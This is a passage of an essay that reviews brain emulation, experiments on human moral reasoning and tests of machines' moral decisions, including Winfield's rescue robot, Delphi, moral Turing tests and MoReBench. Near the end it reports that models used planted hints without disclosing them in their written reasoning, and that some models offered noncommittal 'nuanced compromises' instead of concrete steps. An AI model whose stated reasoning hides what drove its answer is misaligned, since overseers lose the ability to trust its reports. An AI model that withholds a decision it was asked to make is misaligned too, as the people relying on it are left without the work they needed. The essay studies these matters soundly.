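Researchers have started using small animals to test whether anyone can build a good enough model of a brain. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model a simulation if it only matches a system's outputs, and an emulation if it produces them by the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would recall the event or report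 having no memory of it.

An emulation needs a map of how neurons connect, recordings of how they behave, and a program that combines the two. The table summarises Zanichelli and colleagues' findings.

| Animal | Map of the connections | Computer models |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Complete, in about ten versions | Some basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | Complete for an adult brain of each sex | Responses of the circuits for feeding and grooming |
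| Young zebrafish | Images complete, checking under way | Separate circuits, such as one for eye movements |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | Pieces of cortex with partly inferred connections |
| Human | One cubic millimetre, about 0.00007% of the brain | Human-sized networks of simplified neurons, as tests of hardware |

Recording neural activity is further behind. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons simultaneously while distinguishing each one. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a roundworm's neurons, usually too slowly to detect individual signals.

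The fruit fly has attracted the most attention in 2026. In March, the company Eon Systems said it had connected an emulation of a fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses (the connections between neurons), to a virtual body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes the company's video, in which the fly rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company had released its brain model but not the link to the body, which is the new part. In September, Google and its partners published a map of a male fly's entire brain and central nervous system. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date.

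Within days, people were posting videos in which virtual flies appeared to play computer games. Mineault (2026) replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". The fly in the title had learned a single track of a rhythm game and made little use of what it saw. A map shows how many connections link two neurons, but not how strong or fast each connection is or how the neurons respond. An influential 2024 model, which Eon built on, gave every neuron the same electrical properties and scaled all the connections by one number, found by trial and error. It still reproduced some simple responses to sugar. Getting a complete map to turn sensation into movement without relying mainly on extra training remains a research problem.

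By Zanichelli and colleagues' standard, even the fly models are some way from emulation. This is weak evidence for Landgrebe and Smith's view, because missing measurements are enough to explain it. The roundworm is a fairer test because it has only 302 neurons. If researchers measured everything that seemed relevant about those neurons, and the model still didn't behave like a worm however much detail they added, they would have reason to suspect that brains do something computers can't simulate.

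A human brain is a far larger project. Mapping the first roundworm cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. At the zebrafish price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and the images would fill at least two billion terabytes. Prices may keep falling. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that researchers could now map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, and predicts that the first human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades.

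Suppose this happens and an emulation of the operator takes over the drone. The emulation would be a program whose morals came from experience, so Passamonti's argument would apply to it. He would have to say that its process kept it from being a moral agent, even though it went through the same steps as the operator, whom he accepts as one. For now, nobody can read those steps from a map of her brain, so anyone who wants to copy them has to infer them from how people behave.

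## Experiments on how people make moral decisions

Psychologists try to infer the steps of moral reasoning from the answers people give, how long they take, and which parts of their brains are active as they decide. Passamonti relies on this research because a claim that machines can't match the human process needs an account of that process. The account in the essay comes from a 2010 paper by Joseph Paxton and Joshua Greene. Passamonti also assumes that people always reach a decision and that their decisions fit their existing commitments, but there is experimental evidence against both.

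### Checking a judgement against other commitments

Paxton and Greene define moral reasoning as consciously checking whether a moral judgement is consistent with one's other moral commitments, which may be general principles or judgements about particular cases. For example, a woman who thinks hospitals shouldn't pay kidney donors may remember that she approves of paying people for blood plasma. She could change her mind about either, look for a relevant difference between them, or leave the conflict unresolved.

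Passamonti turns this definition into the constraint on the drone's moral question, which permits an act only if it is consistent with every prior commitment. This is much stricter than the check Paxton and Greene describe, because a person can keep a judgement that fails that check. Their definition also covers only conscious reasoning, so people might make many moral decisions without moral reasoning as they define it.

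A complete check would often be impractical anyway. The number of combinations of acts can grow as fast as the number of the flood coordinator's plans did, and under Stenseke's Moral Tractability Thesis, nobody could reasonably expect a person to compare them all.

### Two models of moral judgement

Greene and his colleagues have developed the dual-process model since 2001. According to the model, some harmful acts provoke an automatic emotional aversion, while a more deliberate process weighs costs and benefits. The aversion tends to produce deontological judgements, which people naturally justify by rights and duties. Deliberation tends to produce utilitarian judgements, which favour the act that does the most good.

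The standard examples are two trolley cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people approve of diverting it. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path, and most people disapprove. Greene argues that people judge the cases differently because the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a much stronger emotional response than the thought of pulling a lever.

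Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, also from 2001, gives deliberation a smaller role. Someone has an intuition that an act is wrong and judges accordingly. She looks for reasons afterwards, mainly to persuade other people, and what she says may change their intuitions. Haidt's best-known evidence is moral dumbfounding, which *Effects of Money on Utilitarian and Deontological Inclinations in Moral Judgments* describes as people's inability to justify their moral choices. For instance, people may keep condemning harmless incest between consenting adults after they run out of reasons.

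In Haidt's model, the woman at the canal probably just saw that she had to help the boy, and only later, when she had to explain herself, worked out why her father could wait. In Greene's model, she may have weighed the boy's danger against her father's worry before she acted.

People's explanations can't easily settle which account is right. Cushman and Greene (2011) describe the view that justifications only add a "veneer of reason" to a conclusion already reached, but they also cite evidence that some justifications are more carefully thought out. For example, people often object to incest because it could harm a child or the family, and other experiments suggest that people reason explicitly about how to minimise harm.

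Passamonti chooses Greene's model over Haidt's because it corresponds to established ethical theories, has experimental support, and focuses on reasoning without relying on intuitions. The last reason is a mistake, because an intuitive response is one of the two processes in Greene's model. Passamonti also gives all three as reasons why the model suits artificial agents. But the essay compares machines with people, so it needs the model that best describes people. If Haidt is right, a machine that can't finish checking its commitments may be failing at something people rarely do.

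### Brain scans, response times and distraction

*An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene et al., 2001) reported two brain-scanning experiments. Nine people took part in each and responded to 60 dilemmas. Some dilemmas were "personal", such as stealing one person's organs to save five others. Others were "impersonal", such as keeping the money from a lost wallet, and the rest had nothing to do with morality, such as whether to take a bus or a train. Brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas.

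The second experiment also measured response times. People who approved of a personal violation took longer to answer than people who disapproved, but the other dilemmas showed no such difference. Greene's team compared this to the Stroop task, in which people are slow to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" is printed in green. They thought that anyone who approved of pushing the stranger had to overcome an emotional response.

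The finding about response times did not hold up. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) describes a reanalysis that traced it to a few dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of people approved of the act. Suppose, for example, that ten people consider a hard dilemma. Five approve, five disapprove, and all of them take six seconds. Another five people consider a pointless murder and reject it in three seconds. Approval then takes six seconds on average and disapproval takes 4.5, although nobody had to overcome anything to approve.

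Other evidence came from brain scans and from distracting people while they decided. *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004) found that difficult personal dilemmas engaged regions associated with abstract reasoning and cognitive control. In 2008, Greene and his colleagues gave 82 people personal dilemmas to read while digits scrolled across the screen. Some of them had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. This task slowed their utilitarian answers but not their deontological ones, as the model predicts. The model also led the researchers to expect fewer utilitarian answers, but the task didn't make them less common.

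Brain injuries provide more direct evidence about causes. Quinlan and Cohen discuss a study of six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead important for emotion. These patients were more willing than healthy people to approve of acts like pushing the stranger. The obvious explanation is that they lacked the usual emotional response. Quinlan and Cohen give this evidence less weight because they think defenders of the model have repeatedly revised their account of which brain region does what to fit new results. Many regions also have several functions, so activity in one of them is weak evidence of a particular mental process.

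### Larger studies and first answers

If utilitarian answers depend on slow deliberation, people should rarely give them at once. Bago and De Neys tested this in 2019 by asking people for their first response to a dilemma, then asking again after they had thought about it. According to Quinlan and Cohen, both answers were utilitarian in about 74% of the pairs, a deontological answer changed to a utilitarian one in about 11%, and both answers were deontological in 10%. So 87.5% of the final utilitarian answers had been utilitarian from the start.

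Experiments that manipulate deliberation have found little effect on moral decisions. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies, with 14,003 participants, that had distracted people, tired them out, hurried them, or encouraged them to think carefully or to trust their instincts. More opportunity to deliberate made answers more utilitarian by 0.06 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance. At that size, a random person from the more deliberative group would give more utilitarian answers than a random person from the less deliberative group about 51.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

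Even this estimate may be too high, because small studies that contradicted the model seem to have been less likely to be published. One standard correction for this bias lowered the estimate to −0.02. The effect was no larger in personal dilemmas, where support for the model should be strongest. It was somewhat larger, at 0.11, in studies that confirmed their manipulation worked, so a modest effect remains possible.

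Individual studies disagree about whether reflection makes utilitarian choices more or less common. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, 543 people under time pressure gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time, compared with 45.3% for 559 people who had to wait before answering. The difference was not significant, but it was in the opposite direction from the model's prediction. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, from 2025, cites earlier studies in which distraction made utilitarian choices less common, as the model predicts, but describes the question as still under debate. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, the main effect of considering one's reasons was greater sensitivity to moral norms, which is hard to reconcile with a model that links reflection to costs and benefits.

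However, Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) present evidence for the link between reasoning and utilitarian answers in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*. Greene now accepts that neither kind of answer is reliably faster, but he still thinks that distinct systems produce them, largely because damage to different parts of the brain pushes judgements in opposite directions. That seems reasonable. The weakest part of the model is the sequence, in which a quick emotional answer comes first and slow reasoning sometimes overrules it.

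Quinlan and Cohen make the more basic objection that a choice doesn't show how the person reached it. If half the participants would push the stranger and half wouldn't, then half may have reasoned about consequences and half about duties, but they may also all have guessed, or all have reasoned about consequences and often made mistakes. The dilemmas also may not offer the intended choice between a utilitarian option and a deontological one. Five professional philosophers examined a commonly used set and judged that only 48% of the personal dilemmas and 45% of the impersonal ones did.

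### Do people always decide?

Passamonti writes that a human operator would always make a new decision, "even if that decision is to continue with the current action". This makes the claim almost impossible to test, because doing nothing while the strike goes ahead counts as a decision to continue when the operator does it, but may count as a failure to decide when the drone does it.

Most experiments on moral judgement can't detect indecision either, because they offer two answers and record one. Quinlan and Cohen describe a partial exception. Participants stood in front of two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenters told them that the five would receive a painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to divert it to the single mouse. Only 16% let the time run out, whereas 34% of people who only read about the situation said they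 wouldn't press the button.

The researchers counted everyone who didn't press the button as having made a deontological decision. Some of the 16% probably had decided to leave the mice alone, but anyone still undecided after 20 seconds would have produced the same result. So would Passamonti's drone if it were stuck in a calculation while its strike went ahead. A second button marked "leave things as they are" would have helped distinguish refusal from indecision.

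*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* reports that 345 people under time pressure, or 66%, gave the utilitarian answer to the switch case. But 345 is 66% of about 523, and the group had 543 people, so about 20 of them seem to have no recorded answer. They may have run out of time or skipped the question for some other reason. Passamonti requires a moral agent to decide within the time available in all circumstances, so even one person who ran out of time would be a counterexample.

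People can also simply prefer not to act. Psychologists use a method called the CNI model to separate this preference from respect for moral rules. It uses four versions of each dilemma, which differ in whether a moral rule forbids or requires the act and whether the act would do more good than harm.

| Version of the dilemma | Someone guided by consequences | Someone guided by norms | Someone who prefers inaction |
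|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting, benefits exceed costs | Acts | Doesn't act | Doesn't act |
| Norm forbids acting, costs exceed benefits | Doesn't act | Doesn't act | Doesn't act |
| Norm requires acting, benefits exceed costs | Acts | Acts | Doesn't act |
| Norm requires acting, costs exceed benefits | Doesn't act | Acts | Doesn't act |

*Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment* explains that in all traditional dilemmas, a person who thinks killing is wrong gives the same answer as one who would rather not get involved. Nobody has a very good measure of how common this preference for inaction is. *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found*, a 2025 replication study, calls the model's measure of it unreliable.

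In Passamonti's example, the human operator may also be in doubt, and a higher-ranking officer standing nearby may then decide for him. Any guarantee that a decision will be made then depends on both of them, and a drone that referred hard cases to the same officer would provide an equally good guarantee.

### Do people keep to their commitments?

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a conjuring trick to test whether people notice when someone reverses their moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles and half rated topical issues. One statement was that governments ought to be forbidden to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism.

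The statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When a participant turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed different statements underneath. The participant's ratings were unchanged, but two of the statements now meant the opposite, for example that governments should be allowed to monitor the traffic. The experimenter then asked the participant to read some of the statements aloud and explain the ratings.

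Participants corrected just under half of the reversals, usually saying they must have misread the statement. But 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Three raters who didn't know the original answers agreed on which side these people were arguing for.

Weak opinions don't fully explain the result. People caught more reversals when they had given extreme ratings, but they still missed 31% of the reversals that turned a 1 into a 9 or a 9 into a 1. People who said they generally held strong moral opinions caught no more reversals than anyone else. Politeness might explain some cases, although the experimenters made corrections easy and later asked leading questions to find anyone who had been suspicious.

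This kind of mistake, known as choice blindness, also occurs outside moral decisions. In the first experiment on it, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters then swapped the faces, so that people explained their choice while looking at the one they had rejected. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 87% of the swaps went unnoticed at the time. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) write in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that researchers have since replicated the effect in several other areas.

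Hall's participants may still have been trying to be consistent. They saw their own rating beside a statement, took it as evidence of what they believed, and defended that belief. Paxton and Greene's check requires people to know their other commitments, and these participants seem to have inferred theirs partly from the ratings in front of them. The check can therefore go wrong even when people apply it sincerely.

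The results also pose a problem for Haidt's model. They fit the idea that justification comes after judgement, since people invented reasons for a view they didn't hold a few minutes earlier. But Hall and colleagues point out that if gut feelings determined people's moral opinions, the reversed statements should have felt wrong, and they suggest that argument plays a larger part in forming moral opinions than models like Haidt's allow. They also see a benefit, since people who can argue for the other side of a complicated issue may be more open to changing their minds.

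### What an emulation would have to copy

None of these experiments could show that human moral reasoning is uncomputable, because a lookup table can match any finite set of answers. The table could also store response times, and a random element could make its answers vary from day to day. A program that matched every recorded answer wouldn't show that the human process is computable either, because people might answer differently from the program in untested cases.

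The experiments can, however, be evidence against particular programs as models of people. In Bago and De Neys's results, most first answers were already utilitarian, which would not fit a program that always began with a deontological answer and let a slower calculation overrule it. A program that weighed duties and consequences together from the start would fit better. The seventeen-step drone does something like this, but it takes the same number of steps for every decision, while people take longer over some dilemmas than others.

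An emulation of people's verdicts would also have to be inconsistent about as often as people disagree with each other and contradict their own earlier verdicts. Emulating their procedure would mean copying their mistakes in keeping track of their opinions. A program that stored its moral opinions in a file and composed a defence of whatever it found there would miss every reversal in Hall's trick, whereas people caught almost half. To match them, its designers could add a second, unreliable memory that was better at retaining extreme opinions. This would be easy to build, but hospitals would not want a triage program that defended any policy someone had secretly put in its file.

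Passamonti requires a moral agent to decide in every case and to act consistently with all its commitments. Many of Hall's participants failed the consistency requirement within minutes, and nobody has shown that people always reach a decision. A machine therefore could not faithfully emulate the participants who failed and also count as a moral agent by Passamonti's standard.

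## Tests of machines that make moral decisions

Passamonti worried that a drone with conflicting commitments might never reach a decision. In 2014, engineers in Bristol saw something similar in a real robot. It was supposed to stop two other robots from driving into a hole, and in 14 of 33 runs it saved neither, although it had time to save one.

### The rescue robot

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot (A) a "consequence engine", which simulates each action A could take next and predicts what will happen to A and to anyone nearby. It rates the danger of each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). In their worked example, a person is walking towards a hole and A has four options.

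| A's next move | Danger to A | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever A does, A chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and right, risking a slow collision to keep the person out of the hole. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield argues that this makes A an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, but not a full one, because it can't choose its own rules or justify its actions.

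In the experiments, a second robot that couldn't detect the hole played the person, and A headed it off every time. The team then added a third robot, also playing a person, and started both at the same distance from the hole. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports that A saved one robot in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

A's failures came from keeping no record of its previous choice, not from undecidability. Every half second, A simulated about 30 possible actions, each for 10 seconds into the future. The simulator ran 600 times faster than real time, so it finished these 300 seconds of simulation on schedule. But A would set off towards one robot, detect the danger to the other, and turn round. It could travel about 5 centimetres between updates, so if it had reversed its choice every time, it would have made no progress towards either robot.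 In the successful runs, small differences in the robots' starting positions and times broke the tie.

Winfield called this dithering, though he later conceded to a reader that his language had been too anthropomorphic, since the robot had no mind to make up. Another reader pointed out that Isaac Asimov had anticipated the problem in *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot that faces two equally bad options picks one at random and sticks to it. Winfield and his colleagues had considered a rule for choosing between the two robots but left it out because they thought ethicists should write it. A rule like Asimov's would probably have helped. A rescued 22 of 66 robots, but it would have rescued at least 33 if it had committed to one robot in each run and been as reliable as it was with only one to save.

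Passamonti's argument, read charitably, is that a moral agent must be guaranteed to respond when the facts change. A responded to new facts twice a second, but it failed because each time it gave no weight to what it had already started.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt this robot's consequence engine as a model and used model checking, an automatic search through everything a model can do, to confirm that it followed the intended principles. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that this required replacing the numerical scores with logical comparisons of how severe an outcome was and who suffered it. The proof covers the engine's choices, but the robot's performance still depends on how well the simulator predicts events. Checking each choice separately also wouldn't reveal the dithering,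 because turning towards either endangered robot was consistent with the rule.

### Predicting people's verdicts

A's designers wrote its moral rule by hand. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took the bottom-up approach and trained a language model, Delphi, on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Most of the judgements came from educated white Americans doing paid online work. Delphi responds to a short description with a short verdict. It classes killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

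On situations held back from its training, Delphi agreed with the workers 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a leading general-purpose model when it came out in 2023. The test measured agreement with these particular workers, and Delphi had been trained on their answers, while GPT-4 had been given no examples of them. Delphi's higher score therefore doesn't show that it had better moral judgement.

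A more demanding test used 259 situations that the researchers made by adding details to simple acts. For example, mowing the lawn late at night is rude, but perhaps not if nobody lives nearby. When a detail made people judge an act more or less favourably, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction. Agreement fell to 74.5% when the comparison also included the size of the change. This is some evidence against Graff's prediction that machines will generalise badly from moral examples, at least for everyday situations.

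Delphi did worse with strange queries. Jiang and colleagues give the example of "performing genocide if it creates jobs", which people can easily reason through but which could lead Delphi to make a mistake that few people would. Delphi also reasonably judged throwing a meatball to be rude, but it judged throwing a metal ball to be dangerous regardless of who might be nearby.

The researchers tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 statements of human rights with 213 kinds of people, which gave 8,094 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, or about 105. When the sentences said that people *should* have the right, it rejected only 0.2%, or about 16. The difference is not necessarily arbitrary, because the two wordings can mean different things. Someone who denies that people in North Korea have a certain right may be describing the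 country without approving of it. The rejections of sentences with "should" are harder to excuse in this way.

Agreement with people is also a poor measure of moral competence because people make mistakes. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares Delphi to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematics questions. That system would repeat common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, so it wouldn't be good at mathematics. The comparison is fair, but a machine meant to emulate people's verdicts has to copy their mistakes too.

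### Blind comparisons

In a moral Turing test, judges compare moral statements by a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. In a variant, they only say which is better. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues ran both versions with 286 American adults in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024).

Each participant read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts included robbing a man at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In each pair, GPT-4 had written one passage and a philosophy student the other. The researchers had picked the best student answers from a class of 68, but used GPT-4's first answer each time. At first the participants didn't know that a computer had written any of the passages, and only seven guessed it.

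Participants rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the students', though no more compassionate. Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect (*r* = 0.64), but this figure mostly reflects how consistently participants preferred GPT-4, and the preference was small. Scores could range from −10, for a participant who always preferred the student, to 10, for one who always preferred GPT-4, and the median was 1.4.

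The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair. They had expected people to do no better than chance at identifying it, but the median participant got seven out of ten right (*r* = 0.74). GPT-4 therefore failed the test of being indistinguishable from a person, possibly because its answers were too good. Its style may also have made it easier to identify. About 70% of participants mentioned word choice, and the same share mentioned length. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters, and the students' averaged 324.

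Style may explain the ratings too. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that it does. This is more likely because almost everyone already agrees that acts such as armed robbery are wrong, so the participants were mainly comparing how well the writers explained something obvious. They also couldn't ask either writer a question.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025) used harder cases and a stronger human opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in a *New York Times* column. Americans rated advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas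 and rated neither source's advice as significantly more nuanced.

A team at the Wharton business school tried to reduce the influence of style by showing GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. They used 20 questions from the column, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine. Penn Today reports that members of the public preferred the model's advice in 59.6% of blind comparisons. That is modestly above the 50% that would mean no preference, but it makes style a less convincing explanation.

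These studies measure whether people like a piece of advice, not whether the advice is right or whether the model would have reached the same verdict as a person. Another kind of test compares the machine's choice directly with an expert's, which *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) calls an ethical Turing test. Choosing the expert is difficult. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program for medical dilemmas. A medical ethicist trained it by rating how each possible response bore on four duties, such as respecting a patient's autonomy, and saying which response was right. MedEthEx needed one definite answer for every case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed and could at best emulate the verdicts of the one who trained it.

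Some philosophers think success in such tests would establish more than this. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) defends a behavioural test as sufficient evidence that an artificial intelligence can act morally. The complete lookup table poses a problem for this view because it would pass without reasoning. A defender could reply that nobody can build the table, so any real machine that passed a long and varied test would have to do more than look up answers. That seems right, but the machine's process could still be very unlike what people do.

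### What a question gives away

The woman at the canal had to notice the boy before she could decide to help him. A model that reads "a woman on her way to the station sees a boy struggling in a canal" skips that step, because the sentence already mentions the boy and leaves out everything else she saw on her walk.

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. It found that only one paper made a model find the morally relevant details in a raw stream of information, and three tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more before judging. All but one tested verdicts, while fewer than half asked for any justification. These tests therefore miss much of what Graff and McDowell regard as moral sensitivity, and a model could do well on them without having it.

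Testers can still learn something from a machine's verdicts about how it reaches them if they change a question in a way that shouldn't matter. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder used this approach in a 2025 study. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that the models in the study preferred inaction even more strongly than people do. A model could in principle be emulating this human bias but exaggerating it.

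The other bias they found is more revealing, because people don't share it. The models' answers depended systematically on whether "yes" or "no" stood for a given choice. Suppose a model tends to answer "no". It may give that answer both when asked whether the woman should stop for the boy and when asked whether she should walk on. A person might be torn between the two choices, but she wouldn't usually pick one because "no" stood for it. This is good evidence that those models reached their verdicts differently from people. Maier advised against relying uncritically on models' moral advice, since it can look compelling without being sound.

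### Grading the reasoning

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. The news page of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May teaches, gives allocating organ transplants as an example of a task where this matters. May and his colleagues argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well when it makes decisions on a large scale.

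Competence in this sense is close to the standard of procedure but less strict. A model must respond to the right considerations, but it doesn't have to go through them in the same order or by the same steps as a person, so the visitor from another planet could be competent.

*MoReBench* (2025) is the most detailed attempt so far to grade moral reasoning. It contains 1,000 scenarios, from whether to eat a friend's unappetising meal to whether an AI research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for what good reasoning about these scenarios should include or avoid. Another language model then checked the reasoning each tested model wrote before its answer against these criteria. The table gives the share of criteria that 14 models satisfied. All of these models date from 2025 and have since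 been superseded, so the figures don't show what models can do now.

| What the criteria cover | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1% to 69.1% |
| Setting out the reasoning clearly | 53.6% | 32.1% to 71.0% |
| Weighing considerations against each other | 47.9% | 26.9% to 65.1% |
| Helping to resolve the dilemma | 50.1% | 27.0% to 71.1% |
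| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% | 72.0% to 85.5% |

(These averages follow from the individual models' scores. The paper's own discussion gives some lower ones, such as 41.5% for weighing considerations.)

The models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at explaining how competing considerations fit together. In a case about AI chess tutors, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the possibility that pupils who relied on a tutor would think less for themselves and play worse in their next tournament. Skill at mathematics or programming didn't predict a model's score.

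The researchers asked experts to write high-quality reasoning of about 500 words for 30 of the scenarios, and these essays scored only 0.53 on average, where 1 is perfect. A second group of experts argued for the opposite conclusions and scored 0.55. Even specialists leave out a lot of what other specialists consider important, so the models' scores don't show that they reasoned half as well as people. The similarity between the two groups' scores also suggests that the criteria reward good reasoning whichever verdict it supports, as a test of procedure should.

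The grading is imperfect too, because the model that did it agreed only moderately well with human graders, scoring about 76 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy. Experts' criteria also describe how people ought to reason, which isn't always how they do reason.

### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A test like *MoReBench* assesses procedure only if the text it grades reflects what the model actually did. There is reason to doubt this for commercial models, because the text is often the developer's summary of the model's reasoning. In several model families, the smaller models also scored higher than the largest, and *MoReBench* suggests that large models may do more of their reasoning without writing it out. If so, the text omits part of the process, and a low score might mean only that a model needed to write less down.

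The researchers also compared the quality of each model's reasoning with the quality of its final response. The correlation across models was 0.21, or 0.47 after correcting for length. With so few models, neither was statistically significant. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the models used their reasoning to produce their responses, since a generally capable model might write both well independently.

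Experiments that change the input are more informative. In a 2025 study that *MoReBench* cites, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. The models often used a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. The questions weren't moral ones and the models are now old, but the method would suit moral questions well, as would swapping two patients' chances of survival.

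People would fail this test fairly often too. In Hall and colleagues' trick, many participants gave sincere reasons for ratings they had never made. So unreliable explanations don't distinguish models from people, and we can't assume that either group's accounts of how they decided are accurate.

### Failing to decide and deciding badly

Winfield's robot is a clear laboratory example of a machine failing to act in time. Language models rarely fail that way, because developers limit how much they can write and how many steps an agent can take, but they can finish writing without deciding anything. *MoReBench* found that the two Anthropic Claude models it tested often analysed a dilemma from a distance and recommended a "nuanced compromise" instead of concrete steps. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that it should provide a balanced analysis, whereas a small Qwen model went straight to possible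 solutions and their consequences.

This kind of indecision is also unrelated to the halting problem, because the model stops on time. Nor is it always a fault. A doctor who asks which of two patients should get the last intensive-care bed may want the model to lay out the considerations so that she can choose. But if the model is running the ward by itself, the same balanced analysis leaves both patients waiting.

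Failures to decide are easier to detect than bad decisions. Anyone with a clock can tell that a robot has missed its deadline, and a nurse can see that nobody has assigned the bed. Delphi's bad verdicts are as short and confidently worded as its good ones, so people have to make their own moral judgement to tell them apart. Failures to decide are also easier to fix. A tie-breaking rule would probably have prevented most of the robot's indecision, but no comparably simple rule would have removed Delphi's prejudices. Its makers reduced them by training it on more judgements about the queries it had got wrong, and the share of human-rights statements it rejected fell from 1.3% to 0.7%.

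A deadline that forces an answer may therefore replace a failure that everyone can see with one that nobody notices.

### How much a sample can show

Suppose a machine agrees with people in all 1,000 randomly chosen test cases. If its true rate of disagreement were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>. This falls below 5% once *p* is greater than about 0.3%, so a tester can be fairly confident that the machine disagrees with people in fewer than 3 cases per 1,000. That still allows up to about 3,000 disagreements in a million decisions.

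Testing more cases lowers the limit, but only for cases of the same kind. The largest set in Snoswell and colleagues' survey has over 97,000 dilemmas, which would lower the limit to about 0.003%, but they are all variants of the trolley problem. A perfect score on them would reveal little about how a machine judges cases about promises. Old questions may also be in a model's training text. And no sample of verdicts, however large, can rule out that a program reaches its verdicts by different steps than people do.

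Failures also prove little about what machines could eventually do. On Delphi's test questions, GPT-3 agreed with people 60.2% of the time without examples, and within three years GPT-4 agreed with them 79.5% of the time.

Better evidence of a lasting limit would be a kind of mistake that people don't make and that persists through every change of model, data and training. The yes–no bias was a candidate because it appeared in different models and under different ways of asking, but a short program could work around it. The program could ask the model each question both ways round and accept a verdict only if it came out the same both times. If the verdicts differed, it could toss a coin or ask a person.
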